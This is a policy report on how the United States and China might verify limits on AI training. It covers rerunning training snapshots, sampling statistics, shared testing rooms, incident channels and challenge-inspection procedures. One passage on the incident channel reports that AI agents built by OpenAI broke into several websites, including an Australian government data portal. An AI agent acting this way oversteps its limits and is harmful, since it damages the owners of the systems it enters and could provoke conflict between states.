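Compute accounting depends on the declared jobs being real. Inspectors can test a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer regularly saves snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors pick two consecutive snapshots at random, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether they arrive at the later one.

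Yonadav Shavit proposed using this idea between states in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), adapting an earlier method called proof-of-learning. As Ansari describes the proposal, software built into the chips would save snapshots and record their hashes, inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips, and the two states would test the logs on a neutral cluster that both trusted. Shavit left later researchers to develop an efficient and provably secure test.

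A successful rerun shows that the declared inputs produce the declared result, but not why the host wanted that result. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might be able to fabricate a plausible series of snapshots without doing the training, so inspectors would need further tests of the code and data.

Reruns can also fail for innocent reasons. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can come out slightly differently if the chips add its terms in another order. Cankaya argues that a host can avoid this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many queries it processed together. He has demonstrated exact reruns with Qwen3 4B, a small language model from China. A commenter on the draft objected that one carelessly written component in a large system would prevent an exact match. Cankaya replied that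 most software for running finished models already gives repeatable results, and the commenter accepted the point for that kind of work but not for training.

### How large a sample do inspectors need?

Nobody could afford to repeat everything, but a modest random sample can be revealing. Divide the site's 90 days of work into a million equal segments and suppose that 1% are not what the host declared. The chance that inspectors find at least one false segment is:

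100 segments checked: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

300 segments checked: 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

These figures would be the same for a site ten times as large, because they depend on the share of false segments and the number of checks. They hold only if the host fixed its records before inspectors chose the sample, the host could not predict the choice, the records cover everything the chips did, and checking a false segment always exposes it. If a check exposed a false segment only half the time, 300 checks would expose at least one 78% of the time.

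The number of checks inspectors need depends on the size of the training run they are looking for. The site can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take up almost a third of its work, and ten random checks would have a 98% chance of finding part of it. A small model for steering drones might take only 10^21 FLOP to train, or one part in 310,000 of the site's work. Inspectors would need more than 900,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore give strong evidence about the largest training runs with few checks, but it is almost useless for finding small military models.

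Even a low chance of detection may deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya borrows this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied cheaters that want to avoid getting caught. Such a cheater holds back if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if exposed is greater than what it expects to gain. The risk of detection won't deter a state that expects to have won by the time anyone finds out.

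### What would a mismatch mean?

In Cankaya's design, a check can fail if the host can't produce the data behind a hash, the rerun gives a different result, or the two sides' computers don't give the same result. Missing data counts against the host at once, because the host promised to keep it. The other failures might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the records, so they lead to an investigation.

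A cheating host could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one honest segment in 1,000 fails its check by accident. In 3,000 checks, inspectors should expect about three false alarms, or about six failures if the host also misdeclares 0.1% of its segments. But an honest site would produce six or more failures about 8% of the time, so inspectors could not be confident that the host had cheated. They would have to examine each failure, which means asking for more access. Poor records had a similar effect in Iraq, which could not account for 6,500 chemical bombs. More access did not settle the matter before the war.

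False alarms will probably be more common if the agreement bans particular uses of AI. A computer can check exactly whether a rerun matches, but deciding whether a conversation about chemistry was an attempt to make a weapon takes judgment. Cankaya suggests giving that task to AI "inspector agents" inside the sealed testing area. Two commenters thought the agents would raise so many false alarms that inspectors would learn to ignore them. The draft leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to later versions, although the value of every earlier step depends on it.

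### Whose computers see the secrets?

To rerun a job, a computer has to read the weights and data that the host is trying to protect. The host could rig a computer it supplies to falsify the result, and the inspectors could rig one of theirs to copy the model. The main designs differ mostly in how they handle this problem.

| Design | Main evidence | Where the test takes place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
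| Shavit | Snapshots saved during training | A neutral cluster | No proven, efficient test |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts, cameras and records of chip use | A data centre both sides trust | Inspectors need more physical access while the technology is unready |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | On the chips or in small clusters that both sides guard | Hosts can probably evade the technical methods until research improves them |
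| Harack and colleagues | Hashes from the chips or from network equipment | A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard | Secret data leave the host's site, though in encrypted form |
| Cankaya | Hashes from network taps | Separate computers for each side, inside the host's site | The rival's computers handle secret data at every site |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. A host that evaded the network taps might still be exposed by a whistleblower or by unexplained electricity use. Three of the layers rely on people and could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on substituting one method for another. Where a privacy-protecting device is not ready, inspectors can often learn the same thing by visiting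 in person, if the host allows it.

Harack and colleagues, like Shavit, would bring the secret data to neutral computers, whereas Cankaya would bring each side's computers to the data. In his design, the host, the inspecting state and a third party each provide a small cluster with no network connection to the outside. All three clusters receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree. Each side can use fast commercial chips that it doesn't fully trust, because its own simpler device withholds the declared result until the chips have finished. A corrupted chip therefore cannot just repeat the answer the host wants.

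A shared building would be easier to guard than hundreds of separate rooms, but an intruder there could reach both countries' secrets. Separate rooms keep the data at home but put the rival's programmable machines next to it. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged machine could send one bit by giving a wrong answer, which would block the result, so he proposes a strict limit on the number of such faults.

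### What works today, and what is still on paper

Governments can already count chips, seal cabinets, install cameras and read power meters. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated physical inspection and rough power monitoring ready for use, based on published work rather than new tests. The mechanisms that would help a treaty most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of training, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

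Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data even from the chip's owner and can certify what ran. According to Ansari, the version on Nvidia's H100 could not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as large training runs. Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues doubt they should, noting that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, and they calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

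Network taps are ordinary commercial products, but no version exists that two hostile states could trust. Cankaya reports that researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a commercial switch to remove hidden messages from network traffic. A treaty would probably need a simpler machine with its rules fixed in the circuits, which nobody has made. The company Amodo Design is studying taps and has begun experiments on wiping a computer's memory in a way that outsiders can verify.

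Nuclear arms control offers an encouraging but limited precedent. Researchers built instruments called information barriers, which measure the radiation from a warhead but show inspectors only whether the warhead passes the test. Cankaya notes, however, that after three decades of work they have not produced a jointly trusted electronic system that can do more than very simple tasks. Rerunning a language model is far more complicated than measuring radiation.

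A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that lets the host prove a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it, could remove the need for a shared testing room. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). At that speed, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. If a site with 200,000 chips used 100 of them for proofs, then after a day without a failed proof, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the site's answers were false. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times as large would need ten times as many chips for the same result, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond what anyone has tested.

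### Would an army declare its site?

This section has so far described a host that is willing to list the site. An army has good reasons not to list it, because the location it gives inspectors would also help anyone planning to bomb the site. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that consider their chips crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all the chips are.

Suppose that declaring a military site would do the army 10 units of harm through exposed secrets and added danger, while getting caught with an undeclared one would do 40. Leaving aside any gain from breaking the agreement, the army will declare the site only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. It might well declare a site that draws 100 MW, but risk hiding one that draws less than 10 MW, which satellites may miss.

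The two governments could exempt a small number of military chips from inspection. This would avoid an argument over the most secret sites, but 10,000 exempt chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. The governments could instead keep the chips under inspection but hide their location. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places while attached equipment continued to report on their use. Engineers would have to ensure that the reports did not reveal the location.

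If the army does declare the site, managed access could protect many of its secrets. As under the chemical weapons rules, the army could cover equipment and let inspectors choose some buildings at random to inspect. It could report electricity use by the month so that a sudden increase would not reveal preparations for an operation. The tests could reveal only one fact, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. The host could also delay inspectors' access to its records until an operation was over. But a three-month delay would outlast the two-month training run in the example, so inspectors might discover a violation only after the army had its new model.

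Some designs would prevent violations instead of discovering them later. Ammann and her collaborators have proposed placing a guarded processor beside each AI chip to block forbidden calculations. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues describe another scheme, in which the host could not open a newly trained model until the inspecting state released a key. This would give the host a strong reason to resolve any doubts quickly, but it would also let the inspecting state withhold the key during a crisis, which few armies would accept.

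Even full cooperation at the data centre would leave most questions about weapons unanswered. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort.

### When better inspection makes agreement harder

Better technology should make inspections less intrusive by letting inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley argues that it can also make them more intrusive. Software that finds a hidden training run in power and network records can also find other information in them. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the state could mobilise its computing for war. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same records with better software in five years.

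In Daley's account, these fears reinforce one another. A host that worries about spying provides less data, which raises doubts about its compliance. Politicians and officials who oppose the agreement cite those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which makes the host worry more about spying. Progress in AI speeds up this cycle because it helps inspectors, spies and cheats all at once.

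Better software could make agreement on inspections harder, but it would not necessarily do so. Suppose inspectors need 100 records a month to have an acceptable chance of catching a violation, each record exposes secrets worth 0.2, and the host will tolerate a total of 25. The total is 20, so the host accepts. Better software then cuts the number of records needed to 60 but raises the secrets exposed by each to 0.5. The total is now 30, and the host refuses. If each record exposed only 0.3, the total would fall to 18 and the software would have made agreement easier. Daley shows how better software could prevent agreement, but he has no measurements of whether the drop in records outweighs the rise in secrets exposed per record.

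His remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question separately from all other information, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The inspectors' promise to ignore other secrets would not be enough.

The steps of the inspection protect military secrets to different degrees. A chip count cannot protect them, because the number of chips is itself the secret. The hashes hide the content of the traffic, but their number could still show how busy the site is unless the tap sends them at a constant rate. A rerun that reports only "match" or "no match" protects secrets best. Even this would fail if inspectors could ask whatever they liked, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities. The host would therefore need to approve the kinds of question in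 advance and limit how many inspectors can ask.

Harack and colleagues sound much more optimistic than Daley, concluding that states could verify many AI agreements today, even assuming that algorithms improve quickly and armies use AI for secret work. The agreements they rate as verifiable now concern sharing knowledge of risks, supplying chips, and pooling resources for a common project, none of which requires a state to open its military computing to a rival. They judge that rules on what data centres may compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. On the hardest cases, then, they and Daley disagree more about whether engineers can find a way in time to check compliance without exposing secrets than about what is possible now.

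Daley regards that separation as unproven against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but these were far simpler than inspecting a working data centre. He recommends joint tests before the two governments fix their positions, and points to the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. The two sides could start with a mock data centre containing no real secrets. One team would try to hide a training run from the inspectors while another tried to recover planted military files from the inspectors' reports. If either team succeeded regularly, the governments could fix the weaknesses it exposed before inspecting a real site.

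## What have the United States and China agreed to disclose about AI, and what would a right to ask add?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to inspect each other's computing sites, or even to answer questions about them.

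### What the leaders put in writing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru in November 2024, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026). A government could keep that promise and still let AI interpret radar data or rank the options its president sees. The article warns that such tools may favour escalation or report threats that do not exist. A rival would also struggle to check the promise, because satellites cannot show whether a person or an AI makes a decision inside a command post.

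AI came up again in trade talks in September 2026. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington that month, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. China's commerce ministry counted an exchange at the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

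Each government published its own account of the summit of 23–25 September. In the Chinese text, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet has nearly the same terms but calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), the name Donald Trump prefers. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

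Only the Chinese text says the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and only the American one, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes Trump's call for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. Neither government defined an AI incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. As War on the Rocks points out, the agreement has no verification or enforcement mechanism, so neither state could use it to check what the other says.

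### What happened in November

Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he expected the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct line on which either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The American state-funded broadcaster VOA reported that he did not say whether the line was working yet.

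Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would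 monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on 28 November. Because only an American official has described the promise, Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to it.

The September agreement called for another exchange of views in November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was in use. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, so either side could claim that as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described the scope and operation of the notification system as unclear.

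The two militaries have more practice at talking. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen meeting to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But these talks can stop when relations worsen. The maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*).

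A tariff dispute could stop an AI dialogue that began in trade talks. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that within two weeks of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China.

### Why a warning is not an answer

The incident channel should help most when an AI system does something its government did not order. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might suspect a deliberate American attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

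Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to its government. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would have anything that involves nuclear command systems reported quickly to both leaders.

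None of these events resembles a buildup. A military data centre that works as intended causes no incident, so its government would have nothing to report. Each government also decides what to send. An American official worried about a new site in China could use the line to ask about it, but nothing published so far obliges the Chinese side to answer.

A warning channel can take on other duties. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These centres later carried routine missile notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended their work to cyber incidents. The equipment made these exchanges easier, but each side sent missile data because separate treaties required it. China and the United States would likewise need a new agreement before their channel could carry answers about data centres.

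### More openness, but no regulation

American officials want to know more about Chinese AI without revealing much about their own. Bessent asked for transparency in September. Less than a week after the summit opened, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", explaining that a country in the lead does not do so (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two men's positions are compatible if transparency means warnings and testing methods, but not if it means that China may ask what an American data centre is doing.

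Trump's reasoning is close to that of the leading state in Daley's account, which stays quiet because disclosure might help its rival catch up. Chan thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead also makes him feel freer to approve talks. A leader could therefore be willing to discuss AI with a rival and still refuse to disclose anything about it.

Each side has also treated the other's interest in restraint as a sign of weakness. Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Either government could interpret a question about a data centre the same way, whatever the motive for asking.

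Most of the analysts quoted above expect modest steps. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. An article in War on the Rocks favours confidence-building measures because AI has both civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect and neither country yet knows how much military advantage it might give up. But it concedes that such measures are easy to abandon and that negotiating them can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

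In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more ambitious proposal, that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. If the scheme worked, a government could settle many doubts about a rival's site without seeing its secrets. But an army that gains from hiding among civilian users would have to give up that cover, and companies' profits give it no obvious reason to do so.

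### How a request might work for one data centre

A data centre can be undeclared only if its government has promised to declare such sites. Suppose China and the United States agree to exchange yearly lists of all data centres that can draw more than 50 megawatts (MW), well above the size at which satellites usually find them. American analysts then notice a 130 MW site in China, enough to power about 100,000 H100 chips, that is missing from the list. Public tenders show that a military research institute has ordered computing time there.

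The agreement should state in numbers when a government may ask for an explanation. For example, it could allow questions about any site that has a capacity above 50 MW, is not on the list, and has a documented link to the armed forces. Russia avoided Ukraine's questions partly by disputing whether its exercises were large enough to count, and a word such as "unusual" would leave room for the same argument. The rule also has to treat neighbouring buildings as one site if they share a substation, or an operator could build three 45 MW halls and declare none of them.

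The link to the armed forces is harder to define. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a large Pentagon cloud contract, so if having a military customer were enough, China could ask about much of the American computing industry. A narrower test would cover only sites where an army reserves capacity or controls entry. The requesting state should be able to rely on commercial satellite images and public documents, so that it can ask without revealing its spies.

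**The questions.** "What is this building for?" would probably bring the reply "scientific research". The following questions are harder to answer vaguely:

| Question | What outsiders could check | What an honest state might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and runs the site, and which public bodies pay for its computing? | Company records and tenders | Sanctions on a supplier |
| How much power can it draw now, and how much in a year's time? | Cooling equipment and substations in satellite images | Very little |
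| How much computing do its AI chips provide, in 8-bit operations per second? | A rough range, worked out from the power | Exposure of smuggled chips, or of weak domestic ones |
| Has any training run there exceeded 10^26 FLOP this year? | Nothing without records from inside | Revealing how far its best developers have got |
| Do the armed forces use more than a tenth of its computing? | Very little without records from inside | Confirming a target for attack |

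The last two questions are still worth asking, because inspectors could test the answers later. But the United States restricts exports of its best chips to China, and on 16 November it also moved to stop Chinese companies from using them through overseas data centres. A truthful answer to the question about chips could therefore reveal smuggled Nvidia hardware at a site and lead to penalties unrelated to the site's military work. Asking for total computing power, without the make of chip, would reduce this danger. Washington could also promise not to use the replies to enforce export controls, though Beijing would have reason to doubt the promise.

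A full answer takes time because officials have to consult the operator and the army, but an operator can delete records in minutes. The agreement could therefore set two deadlines. Within 48 hours, the host would preserve the site's logs and send a hash of them, so that it could not alter them unnoticed. It would then have 10 days to answer, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a request sent on the first day would bring an answer well before the run ended.

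The reply to a request should come from a permanent office that can demand information from companies and the armed forces. Triolo suggests that technical staff for an incident channel could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. These staff could also draft the questions and check the replies. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has command of the armed forces, so a reply that came only through the trade talks might omit information held by the military. The military working group on crisis communication could handle the question about military use.

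To protect secrets, the two offices would keep the replies private. The host state could answer in ranges, such as 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents, and could decline a question if it offered another way to settle the point. Both states would have the same right to ask, and a limit of perhaps six requests a year would keep either from mapping the other's whole industry. Triolo thinks how long an incident channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information, and a right to ask would expose more of that information than an incident channel would.

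The two governments need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failed answer. This would include a late reply, a question left unanswered with no alternative offered, or a power figure that satellite images contradict. The requesting state could then send one further question, and after that call a meeting of technical staff to review the images. If doubt remained, the host would choose between handing over power records and letting visitors into part of the site under managed access. The matter would go to the leaders only after this step. No penalty would be automatic, since a host that expected punishment for disclosing something awkward would be less likely to disclose it.

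This procedure would give the United States a few Chinese claims that it could check, though it would reveal little about China's intentions. A refusal to answer would also mean more than it does now, because China has never agreed to answer American questions and can ignore them even if it has nothing to hide.

### Who should be able to order an inspection?

The procedure above leaves the last step to the host, which may offer too little. Two published proposals would give that decision to others.

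One is a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Under Article X, any member state could ask a new international agency to inspect a suspected site. The agency's Executive Council could seek more information first, and would need a majority vote to approve an inspection. The host would then have 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

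The inspectors would come from lists prepared in advance, and both the accused and the accusing state would have to approve them. There could be at most 20 challenge inspections a year on a member's territory unless the council changed the limit. Inspectors could share only information relevant to the treaty. The draft also forbids members from hiding sites from one another's satellites and offers asylum to whistleblowers, who might be the only people able to say what a site's computers were doing.

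The 24-hour rule is much stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a host can keep inspectors out of a site for days. But the voting rule is weaker. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, whereas this one would need a majority in favour. On a council of 41 members, the same size as the chemical weapons council, a powerful state would need 31 votes to block a chemical weapons inspection. It could block this one by persuading 21 members to vote no or abstain. The accused state could also delay a visit by objecting to inspectors, unless the advance lists had settled who could take part.

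Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteer. An abnormal pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

However, automatic triggers might produce more alarms than inspectors could handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 500 large data centres, five of which hide forbidden training runs. Each year the trigger flags 80% of the violators and 10% of the innocent sites. This gives four real cases and about 50 false alarms, more than the 20 inspections the draft treaty allows. If inspectors chose 20 of the 54 sites at random, each of the four violators would have a 37% chance of a visit.

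A right to ask would reduce the number of sites that need inspection. Suppose each site that met the trigger first received a written question, which four in five innocent sites could answer convincingly and no violator could. About ten innocent sites would remain along with the four violators, and inspectors could visit all 14. If half the violators could give convincing false answers, two would avoid inspection, but inspectors would still visit the other two.

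### Who would set the triggers?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of their triggers to later work, although much of the political argument would be about it. If the two governments published the trigger, a violator would know which threshold to stay below. It could spread a training run over several sites, or run pointless calculations to keep its power use constant. A secret trigger would be harder to evade, but a host would have to open a military site on the basis of software it could not examine.

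Officials at an international agency could adjust the triggers, if the agency could hire people who understood them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the agency would have to revise its rules often. Each revision could shift the burden from one country to the other. A trigger based on size would fall mainly on the United States, which has more of the world's large data centres, while one based on missing public records would fall mainly on China.

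Neither power seems likely to accept either design soon. An outside council that could order inspectors into American data centres within 24 hours is close to what Trump means by globalist regulation. China's government has called for keeping AI under human control, but its published accounts of the 2026 summits contain no offer to admit inspectors or supply the electricity data that automatic triggers would need. The government has long preferred stating its intentions to disclosing figures on its capabilities. It could also suspect the monitors of gathering evidence for export controls.

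A trigger that led only to a question would require less of them. Each government would apply the agreed conditions to evidence it already had and send a standard form, and both would still control who entered their sites. The form would look less like an accusation if each side sent several every year. They could practise in the dialogue agreed in September, starting with a declared civilian data centre that each side chose from its own territory. Their technical staff could learn which questions the other side could answer within ten days, and which answers the satellites could confirm.
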